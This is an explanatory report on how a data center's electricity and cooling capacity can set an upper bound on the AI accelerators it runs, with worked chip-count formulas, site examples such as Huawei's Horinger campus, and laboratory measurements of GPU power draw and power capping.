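# Electricity and cooling as an upper limit on a data center's AI compute

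## Why power and heat limit the chips a site can run

An accelerator is a processor built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. At full speed, each one draws hundreds of watts, or more than a thousand in the newest servers, and turns practically all of that power into heat. A data center can therefore run only as many accelerators as its power supply and cooling equipment can support. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using this limit to check what data centers declare about their chips.

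The proposals assume some rule, domestic or international, that restricts AI hardware or the work done on it. Under such a rule, the operator of a data center reports its chips to a verifier, an outside party that checks the report. Checking the listed chips is easier than checking that the list is complete. Inspectors can count the listed chips and read their serial numbers. Some accelerators also support remote attestation, in which the chip signs a message with a key held in its hardware. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the signature proves the identity and configuration of the accelerator at the other end of the connection. But signatures from the listed chips don't show whether the operator has other chips that it left off the list.

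Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, listed where the missing chips could be: among the declared machines in a declared server room, in parts of the building that supposedly hold no chips, or in a secret room. Some later technical work doesn't cover undeclared chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, but put undeclared hardware outside their scope. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists even proving remotely which chips make up a single cluster as an unsolved problem. A verifier would therefore like an upper bound on how many chips a site can run that doesn't depend on the operator's list. Electricity is the obvious candidate because chips can't compute without it.

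### From the grid to the chip

A large data center usually takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line. A substation at or near the site lowers the voltage, and switchgear (the breakers and conductors that divide the supply and isolate faults) distributes the power to the buildings. In an outage, batteries supply power for the first moments until generators take over. The generators typically burn diesel, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, and the plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 of them. Some sites also have their own power plants for everyday supply.

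*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes how power is distributed in a 150-megawatt (MW) data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings with twelve main switchboards each, and a typical main switchboard is rated at around 3 MW. These feed smaller switchboards, which feed power panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW). The panels supply the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside each rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

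Each device on this path limits the total power drawn by everything downstream of it, so the most restrictive device sets the limit even when the ratings below it add up to more. Meta often installs panels whose combined ratings exceed what the switchboard above them can carry. This gives it freedom in placing racks, and it manages the load so that the switchboard stays within its rating.

Cooling equipment draws power from the same switchboards as the computers. Meta planned for each main switchboard to supply 2.7 MW to computers and 300 kW to cooling, but this split is not physically fixed. In summer, the cooling load has at times exceeded the plan. When the cooling load falls, the switchboard can supply more power for computing.

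### From the chip to the outside air

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Its results leave the building as signals in optical fiber, which carry a negligible amount of power. By conservation of energy the electricity has to come out as heat. For the site as a whole,

$$P_{\text{in}} = Q_{\text{out}} + \frac{dE_{\text{stored}}}{dt},$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ is the electric power going into the equipment, $Q_{\text{out}}$ is the rate at which heat leaves the site, and $E_{\text{stored}}$ is the energy held in batteries, cooling water and the building itself. The storage term can matter for minutes or hours. Over days it averages out to nearly nothing, and heat out equals electricity in.

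Electricity use and heat output are thus two measurements of the same load, taken on different equipment. Having both is useful because one can include power that the other misses. A utility's meter records only the electricity that passes through it, but the heat leaves the site regardless of which generator supplied the power.

Epoch AI explains that in a modern AI data center, liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers its heat to water, which carries it out of the server rooms. A chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, then moves the heat either into a second water loop that ends in an evaporative cooling tower or directly into air that fans pull across its coils. The transfer to outside air or water is called heat rejection. Chillers, pumps and fans also use electricity, which becomes heat too, so the site rejects somewhat more heat than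 its computers produce.

AI racks need so much cooling equipment because they are so dense. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs uses more than 100 kW, while a typical rack in other data centers uses about 10 kW. Meta's building had no central liquid cooling, so each rack of GPUs has two racks of equipment beside it to transfer heat from the coolant to the room's air. If cooling falls short, the chips overheat and slow down. The lower of a site's power and cooling capacities therefore limits what it can run for long.

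### Units, ratings and slack

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy used at that rate in an hour. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which averages about 1 gigawatt (GW) over the year's 8,760 hours. Equipment limits are given in watts, but electricity bills are mostly in watt-hours, and an average calculated from a bill doesn't show how high the load went on a particular afternoon.

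IT power is the power that servers, storage and network equipment use. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as total data center energy divided by IT energy. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity instead of energy. Epoch AI counts 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility capacity across 96 AI data centers, a peak PUE of about 1.3. A site with 100 MW of facility power can give its IT equipment 77 MW if its peak PUE is 1.3, and 91 MW if it is 1.1. A verifier who knows only the facility power therefore has to assume a low peak PUE to get a cautious upper bound on IT power, unless there is evidence for a higher one.

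Rated chip power, or TDP (thermal design power), is the sustained power that a chip and its cooling are designed for. It is 700 W for the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022. The rest of the server also draws power, so each installed chip requires more than its rating. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Epoch AI gets nearly the same figure by multiplying rated chip power by 1.82 to account for the other hardware, before it applies the PUE (power usage effectiveness), the multiplier for cooling and other facility overhead.

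An operator can also set a chip to draw less than its rated power and accept some loss of speed, which engineers call power capping. The GB200 can draw up to 1,200 W, but Ardestani and colleagues found that Meta's cluster as a whole would do the most work with each GPU limited to 80% of its maximum, because the saved power allowed for more GPUs. Power capping is ordinary commercial practice, so dividing a site's power by the rated power of its chips can underestimate the maximum number of chips it can run.

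The nameplate rating of a transformer, chiller or similar unit is the maximum load that its manufacturer states for it under set conditions. Redundancy is spare equipment that keeps the site running when a unit fails. N+1 means one spare, so a site that needs four chillers installs five. It is safer for the verifier to count the fifth chiller toward the limit, because an operator willing to go without a reserve can use it for extra load. Counting it also makes the limit looser.

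Slack is the gap between the calculated limit and the load of the declared chips, and undeclared chips could run within it. Even a modest percentage of slack can be a large amount of power. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At a site with 100 MW of facility power, that leaves 20 to 40 MW, enough for roughly 12,000 to 24,000 more H100s at 1.3 kW each and a PUE of 1.3. Commercial pressure tends to reduce slack. Meta's engineers, for example, regard power as scarcer than chips and plan to leave as little of it unused as they can.

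Sites mix chips of different generations, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one H100, which Epoch AI measures in 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power. That is roughly 0.8 kW for each, compared with 1.3 kW for an actual H100 in its server. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same power limit allows more H100-equivalents with each generation.

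### Chips owned, chips running and computation done

A site's power supply doesn't limit how many chips its operator owns, because chips in storage draw no power. Counts of owned chips have to come from other records, mainly of sales, which don't show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total.

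Power limits the number of chips that can run at the same moment. An operator with twice as many chips as the supply can carry could run them in turns, but never all together at full power. Other computers at the site draw on the same supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls facility power a coarse proxy for computing, partly because it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. This is a serious weakness when trying to identify the work, but it matters less for an upper bound, because assuming that every watt goes to accelerators can only make the bound too high.

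Computation done is the number of operations that chips complete over a period. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates it as peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators. Power constrains this quantity only through efficiency, and efficiency varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a machine as

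$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy that each operation costs, and $P_0$ is everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. A meter gives $P$ alone. The operator controls $r$, which depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the chip's voltage and where the data sit in memory. Nvidia's A100, for instance, has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second on its general-purpose cores in a 32-bit format and 624 trillion on its specialized cores in an 8-bit one. The same power reading is thus compatible with very different amounts of work. In their worst case for A100s, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden computation of 1.16 times what the machine could do in the whole period in its declared format.

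This result weakens the case for estimating computation from a power meter, but it doesn't apply directly to counting chips. An upper limit on the number of running chips depends instead on the least power at which an accelerator is still worth running. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses a separate question, whether the pattern of a site's power draw can distinguish training a model from serving it to users.

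### Where the proposals come from

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, included energy monitoring among the methods a state could use without the other side's consent. A state would obtain data from the grid, by espionage or with its own measuring devices, estimate a data center's operations from the energy it receives, and judge whether the facility was larger than an agreement allowed. As a precedent, they cited economists who have checked China's reported growth against its energy consumption. They warned that such coarse readings might catch only large violations. Kimpson and colleagues' findings suggest that estimating operations from energy is the least reliable step.

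Scher and Thiergart called the check at a known site power accounting. It compares the site's actual power draw with the draw expected from the type and number of declared chips, to gain confidence that there are no others. They listed it among many other mechanisms and considered it difficult where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI chips, share a building. To locate hardware, they preferred tracking chips from the factory onward, because secret data centers might be too easy to build.

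*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates undeclared uses of declared clusters from undeclared clusters, and divides the latter into those inside known data centers and those standing alone. Power accounting is suited to detecting undeclared clusters inside known data centers, but the paper proposes using power meters to help confirm that the reported work of declared clusters adds up. For hidden clusters, it relies on chain-of-custody checks, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services, with inspections and satellite images as supplements.

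Most proposals that mention power would use it to find sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements and found that five include power monitoring as a way to detect hidden capacity. The most concrete is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would require monitoring for any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues rate electrical power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or below. Ten thousand H100s with their servers draw about 13 MW, while 16 draw about 21 kW, a fifth of what a single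 rack of Blackwell GPUs uses.

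## Calculating the most chips a power supply can run

The figure of 13 MW for 10,000 H100s comes from multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. To find the most chips a site can run, a verifier instead starts with the power available to the site, subtracts the part that never reaches the accelerators, and divides the rest by the rated power of one chip. The answer depends heavily on which chip and which overheads the verifier assumes.

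### From facility power to a chip count

Dividing facility power by peak PUE gives IT power. Part of the IT power goes to storage, network switches and ordinary servers, and the AI servers get what remains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database defines the IT overhead as total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers. Inside those servers, the accelerators share the supply with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. The server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the rated power of its accelerators. Putting the steps together,

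$$N = \frac{P_{\text{facility}}}{\text{PUE}_{\text{peak}} \times P_{\text{chip}} \times k_{\text{server}} \times k_{\text{IT}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $P_{\text{chip}}$ is the rated power of one chip, and $k_{\text{server}}$ and $k_{\text{IT}}$ are the two overheads. Multiplying $N$ by the speed of one chip in H100-equivalents gives the site's total computing speed.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites run by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence about the particular site. The higher value is close to the average PUE of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centers of 30 MW or more. Google's average in 2025 was 1.09. Peak PUE should be somewhat higher than average PUE because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days.

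Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and checking Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The server overhead for the H100 is 1.82, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* derives from the specifications of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX H100 server. For the GB200 NVL72, Epoch AI gives a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, so the server overhead is 1.74 / 1.14, or about 1.53. Epoch AI also uses the combined factor of 1.74 for chips from companies other than Nvidia.

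With these factors, an H100 needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1,452 W of IT power. This is more than the previous section's 1.3 kW, which covered the server but included no separate allowance for other IT equipment. Each GPU in a GB200 rack is rated at 1,200 W and needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 W.

A SpaceX securities filing provides a check on the GB200 figure. It describes a cluster at the company's Colossus 2 site in Memphis with about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets as the power of the GPU servers. That is 1.91 kW per GPU, about 4% more than the 1.83 kW from multiplying 1,200 W by 1.53. The difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

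### Rated power and speed of different chips

The table applies the formula to a site with 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.2, which leaves 83.3 MW of IT power. Most of the ratings and speeds come from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The 1,200 W for the GB200 is the maximum that Meta's engineers reported. The GB300 figure is derived from the server power in SpaceX's filing (220 MW for 110,000 GPUs) instead of a chip rating. Speeds are peak values in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

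| Chip | Rated power | Peak 8-bit speed | H100-equivalents per chip | IT power per chip | Chips at a 100 MW site | H100-equivalents at a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1,979 | 1.0 | 1.45 kW | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200 racks) | 1,200 W | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.09 kW | 40,000 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300 racks) | – | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.28 kW | 37,000 | 92,000 |
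| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 1,840 | 0.93 | 0.66 kW | 126,000 | 117,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 1,330 | 0.67 | 0.87 kW | 96,000 | 65,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | 700 | 0.35 | 0.70 kW | 120,000 | 42,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 1,500 | 0.76 | 1.22 kW | 68,000 | 52,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's TPU v7, one of the newer chips entering service, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is planned for the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip roadmap lists it at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the rate of an H100.

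Misreading industry figures can make a chip count wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic, and those speeds are double what most work can reach. A GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs and one ordinary processor, so an NVL72 rack holds 36 GB200s but 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales estimates explains that when Nvidia's chief executive spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so there were three million GPUs. It also notes that GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks have speed ratings about 10% above those of B200s and B300s sold on their own.

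The GB300 row shows less compute from 100 MW than the row for the product it replaced, mostly because the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists the same 8-bit speed for both GPUs, and much of the B300's improvement is in 4-bit arithmetic. A B300 sold on its own can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about three times its 8-bit speed, while the usual ratio is two. A limit in H100-equivalents therefore understates what a site full of B300s could do with work that runs well at 4 bits, which includes much of the work of serving models to users.

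### Working through the 100 MW example

A supply of 83.3 MW can run 57,400 H100s at 1,452 W each, or 39,900 B200s in GB200 racks at 2,088 W each. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, those B200s amount to 101,000 H100-equivalents. Using SpaceX's reported server power per GPU, multiplied by the IT overhead of 1.14, would give 38,300 GPUs, or 97,000 H100-equivalents. With a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, the same site could run 49,000 H100s or 34,000 B200s.

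Switching from H100s to B200s cuts the number of chips by 30% but raises total computing speed by about 75%. A power supply can run the most chips if they are the kind that draws the least power, which can be quite a poor chip. For example, 100 MW could run 213,000 of Google's TPU v5e, rated at only 225 W, but together they would be worth just 42,000 H100-equivalents. A limit on the number of chips of any kind would therefore be very loose and a poor measure of capability. It makes more sense for a rule to set its limit in H100-equivalents, calculated using the chip that does the most computing per watt.

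### Why an upper bound needs different inputs

The numbers so far are best estimates. They use a typical value for each factor, so they could be too high or too low. This is the right approach for estimating the size of the AI industry. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at once. It multiplied the chips' total rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. If 2.5 is a little high, the estimate of electricity use is also a little high.

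The same error has the opposite effect on a chip count, making it too low. For GB200 racks, the combined factor of 1.74 and the peak PUE of 1.2 multiply to 2.09. Using 2.5 instead would give 33,000 B200s at the 100 MW site rather than 40,000. A verifier relying on that number could miss thousands of chips. An upper bound therefore needs the lowest plausible value for every overhead.

Google's average PUE of 1.09 is a reasonable low value. It is a yearly average rather than a peak, but on a cold day the cooling equipment needs less power than at its peak, and the site can use the difference to run computers. The lowest possible IT overhead is 1, which would mean that all the IT power goes to AI servers. That is unrealistic for a large training run, whose servers need storage and a network between them, but less so for serving models that fit in a single rack. With a PUE of 1.09, an IT overhead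 of 1 and a server overhead of 1.53, the site can run 50,000 B200s, or 127,000 H100-equivalents, about 25% more than the best estimate.

If the operator has declared 30,000 B200s, the best estimate leaves room for another 10,000 and the upper bound leaves room for another 20,000. The slack therefore doubles, although the total number of chips rises by only 25%. The more of its capacity an operator declares, the larger the percentage change in slack from a small change in an overhead.

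The choice of chip can matter more than the overheads. On the values in the table, Google's TPU v6e does the most computing per watt, and with the low overheads, 100 MW would run TPUs equivalent to about 147,000 H100s. This result is less certain than the one for the B200 because it uses the server overhead of an Nvidia rack. Whether the bound should include the TPU depends on the operator. Google has many TPUs, and outside customers such as Anthropic began buying them in 2026, but many companies have never had any. A verifier needs evidence about supply, such as sales records or export controls, before it can leave the most efficient chip out of the calculation.

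Nvidia's Rubin generation could raise the bound much further, since Nvidia claims that it delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that ratio held for peak 8-bit speed, 100 MW of Rubin GPUs would come to more than 500,000 H100-equivalents. It may well not hold, because manufacturers can measure performance on whichever workload or number format shows the largest gain. A verifier should use the chip's rated power and 8-bit speed in the formula, rather than the claimed ratio, as soon as an operator could have the chips.

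Even with the low overheads, the formula can underestimate the maximum number of chips if it uses their rated power. Meta's 150 MW data center has 83,000 GPUs in GB200 racks. At 2,088 W each, 150 MW would run only 72,000 of them, even with no power set aside for cooling. Reducing the IT overhead to 1 raises the result to 82,000, still slightly below the real number. Power capping probably explains part of the gap. A strict upper bound therefore needs a lower figure for chip power, which has to come from laboratory measurements.

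The site's power figure is itself uncertain if it comes from outside observation rather than a meter or a contract. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To stay on the safe side, a verifier using such an estimate would raise 83 MW of IT power to 117 MW, which raises the maximum number of chips in proportion. This adjustment is larger than the one for all the overheads combined.

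### More computing from the same megawatts

A limit in H100-equivalents goes out of date as chips become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs, measured in 16-bit operations per second per watt, had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. In its database of GPU clusters, however, Epoch AI assumes a slower 26% a year for future systems whose chips have no published specifications.

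In 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's main data center GPUs have improved at a pace closer to the slower rate. The A100, which first shipped in June 2020, provides 0.79 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of rated power. The H100 followed in late 2022 with 1.43, and the B200 in late 2024 with 2.1 in its GB200 form. The improvement from the A100 to the B200 is about 25% a year, and it is larger for work that can use the 4-bit format.

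A 100 MW site that can run 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 could run about 320,000 in 2031 if chip efficiency improves by 26% a year, or about 540,000 if it improves by 40%, without any new power lines or cooling equipment. The operator would have to replace its chips, which is expensive, but operators do this anyway. An agreement that capped megawatts as a way to cap computing would therefore allow three to five times as much computing after five years, so the verifier has to recalculate the limit whenever a more efficient chip becomes available.

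Physics does put an end to this eventually. Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, sets the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A B200 in a GB200 rack uses 1,200 W for 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is about 80 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement. A single 8-bit multiplication erases hundreds of bits in ordinary circuits, and real transistors have to switch with far more than the minimum energy to be reliable. Chips also spend energy moving data along wires and lose some through leakage. Conventional silicon will run into these practical limits long before it gets near Landauer's. Still, a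 thousandfold improvement at 40% a year would take about 20 years, so Landauer's limit is no help in setting a bound for the next few.

Manufacturing is a more immediate constraint, and it doesn't affect every country equally. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter with its leading process, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC will use for Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly two-to-one advantage through 2030. Smaller transistors generally use less energy per operation, although density isn't a direct measure of efficiency. The most efficient chip an operator can get can therefore depend on where it is and whose chips it can buy.

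### Huawei's Horinger site

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from the visible cooling equipment that four buildings at Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could support 286 MW of IT power. They took three of the buildings to be operating, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

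Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of IT power for the chips now running, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counts 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 0.85 kW each. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power as Horinger but nearly 14 times as much computing speed. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from chip and server efficiency, so comparing the sites by megawatts alone would overstate Horinger's computing speed relative to Colossus 2 by that factor.

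These figures also suggest that the table overstates how many Huawei chips a power supply can run. The 170 MW works out to about 1.5 kW per chip, while the standard factor of 1.74 would give a little under 1.2 kW. Huawei's servers may need more supporting equipment. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in one, and longer connections tend to use more power. A best estimate for a site with Ascend chips should use the higher overhead, but an upper bound should keep the lower one unless the verifier knows which servers are inside.

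Epoch AI expects the fourth building to begin operating in December 2026, which would bring the campus to 104,000 H100-equivalents on 216 MW. The cooling equipment could support 286 MW, but Epoch AI scales down the buildings' capacity based on a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for data centers in the Horinger area. That is sensible for a best estimate. However, empty racks can be filled, so a verifier calculating an upper bound would start from the full 286 MW.

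A supply of 286 MW could run about 138,000 H100-equivalents using Huawei chips at the site's present efficiency, or about 346,000 using Nvidia B200s in GB200 racks. Evidence that the campus contains only Huawei chips therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 2.5, far more than refining the PUE or the overheads would change it. At Horinger this evidence is fairly good, since Huawei owns the site, makes its own accelerators and describes the servers it has installed there. A verifier would have less reason to rule out Nvidia chips at a Chinese cloud company that buys from several suppliers.

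The supply of Ascend chips doesn't lower the limit much. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had used about 11% of the stock by August. That left plenty of chips that could have filled its empty racks.

Efficiency doesn't always rise with a new generation. A sixth building at Horinger, due in early 2028, is supposed to hold Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI projects that it will add 135 MW of IT power but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent would need 3.6 kW, much more than in the buildings already there. Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950 than in the 910C, probably to get more working chips from each wafer, and the 950's 8-bit speed is lower as a result. The projection rests on several assumptions about a building that was still under construction in August 2026. If the projection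 is right, a verifier who applied the general efficiency trend of 26% or 40% a year to this building would overestimate its computing speed by several times.

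## Laboratory measurements of power draw and computation

Meta runs more GPUs on 150 MW than their power ratings seem to allow. Manufacturers publish ratings so that engineers can plan for the worst case, which most workloads never reach. To estimate how many chips a given amount of power can run, a verifier therefore needs measurements of servers at work. Laboratory measurements also bear on the harder problem of how much computation could produce a given power reading.

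### Measured and rated power

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues tested a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The server is rated at 10.2 kW, which equals the power of eight 700 W chips multiplied by the server overhead of 1.82. They measured power at the rack's power distribution units, so the figures include the ordinary processors, memory and fans. While training a language model with 13 billion parameters, the server drew a median of 7.92 kW with its GPUs 93% busy. A stress test that loaded the GPUs and processors as heavily as possible peaked at 8.48 kW, 17% below the rating.

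Much of the difference between the peak and the rating probably comes from components other than the GPUs. Eight H100s drawing their full 700 W each would use 5.6 kW. That would leave 2.9 kW of the peak for the rest of the server, compared with 4.6 kW under the rating.

Each rack at Brookhaven supplies 70 kW to five of these servers, which leaves 27% of the supply in reserve if the servers draw their rated power. Latif and colleagues concluded that a sixth server would fit without reducing the reserve. Six servers at the measured peak draw 50.9 kW, about the same as five at their rated power. A verifier who assumed rated power and the same reserve would therefore count five servers per rack instead of six and underestimate the number of chips.

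Because one server may not represent a large cluster, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) also uses published data from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that trained models on up to 64 servers at a time. The highest average in any run was 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rated power, and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW.

The servers in a large training run work in step, so their power draw falls together while they wait for each other's results and then rises together. Newkirk and colleagues estimated that the draw of a cluster of 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds. The power supply has to carry the peaks unless the operator smooths them out, for instance with batteries. Using the stress-test peak instead of rated power raises the estimate of how many H100s the 100 MW site could run from 57,400 to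 69,000. Using the highest training average raises it to 75,000, which is the safer number for an upper bound.

Blackwell GPUs come closer to their rated power on some workloads. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested servers with eight B200s, rated at 1,000 W each in this version, and servers with eight B300s, rated at 1,100 W each. They read the power from one GPU's own sensor, so their figures exclude the rest of the server. On a large image-recognition transformer, the same general type of network as a language model, both chips averaged 92–97% of their rated power in training and inference. On convolutional networks, an older design for images, the B200 drew 58–80% of its rating and the B300 drew 36–57%.

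On one convolutional network, the B300 used 36% of its rated power but ran at 18% of the B200's speed. Zand and colleagues think it drew so little power because it was idle between many small steps. Nvidia's software for the new chip was perhaps immature, though they had not yet run the test that would confirm this explanation. Rated chip power is a fair estimate of actual draw for GPUs doing large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training a language model.

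Power draw varies much more during language model inference. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. With few requests to process together, its computing cores spend most of their time waiting for data. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that a GPU rated at 700 W drew 150–215 W in this state. With large batches of requests and long outputs, the draw rose close to 700 W.

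| Hardware and work | Measured draw | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-H100 server, idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Eight-H100 server, training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Eight-H100 server, training the same classifier in large batches | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Eight-H100 server, training a language model | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Eight-H100 server, full stress test | 8.43 kW | 83% |
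| B200 GPU, training an image transformer | 930 W | 93% |
| B300 GPU, training an image transformer | 1,010 W | 92% |
| B300 GPU, inference on a convolutional network | 400 W | 36% |
| 700 W GPU, generating text with a light load | 150–215 W | 21–31% |

This spread is a serious problem for power accounting, because how much power the declared chips should draw depends on their workload. The runs that Newkirk and colleagues collected averaged from 4.6 to 7.79 kW per server, although every server had eight H100s. Suppose a site declares 1,000 such servers and its meters show an IT load of 7.79 MW. All 1,000 could be training language models, or they could be running the lightest job in the data, which would draw 4.6 MW and leave enough power for about 410 undeclared servers at the higher draw.

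A server's energy use can be predicted much more accurately when its workload is known. Newkirk and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the type of neural network and the number of operations in each training step. Its predictions of the energy used in a run were off by about 11% on average, and by about 5% on runs outside the data used to fit it. Multiplying the running time by the server's rated power gave an average error of 37%. A verifier would have to confirm the declared workload by some other means before relying on the model.

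### Power capping experiments

An operator can cap a GPU's power with a single software setting. Under a cap, the H100 and H200 slow their computing cores but keep their memory at full speed, so the loss of speed depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the work.

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s at power caps from 200 to 700 W, with 50 runs per chip at every cap. The two chips have the same peak speed, but the H200 has faster memory. On large matrix multiplications, raising the cap by 100 W added only about 10% to the speed between 500 and 700 W, but much more between 200 and 400 W. On a test that only streams data through memory, the H100 kept its full speed at 200 W, while the H200 began to slow at 300 W.

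The H200 also drew about 250 W in the memory test when its cap was 200 W. A power setting therefore does not prove how much power a chip draws, even when the operator reports the setting honestly.

For language models, the best data come from Emerald AI, a company that develops software for making data centers' power demand flexible. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, made 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s, again with caps from 200 to 700 W. They summarized each job with a power flexibility index,

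$$\text{PFI} = \text{average over caps of } \frac{1 - P/P_{\max}}{1 - T/T_{\max}},$$

where $P$ and $T$ are the GPUs' power and training speed under a cap, and $P_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the same quantities without one. An index of 2 means that cutting power by 20% costs 10% of the speed. The jobs ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so speed always fell by a smaller percentage than power did. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had a median of 1.27. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token and depend more on memory, and their indices were higher. A smaller set of runs on H100s gave similar results, with a median difference of 3.5%.

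| Source | Chip | Work | Caps | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
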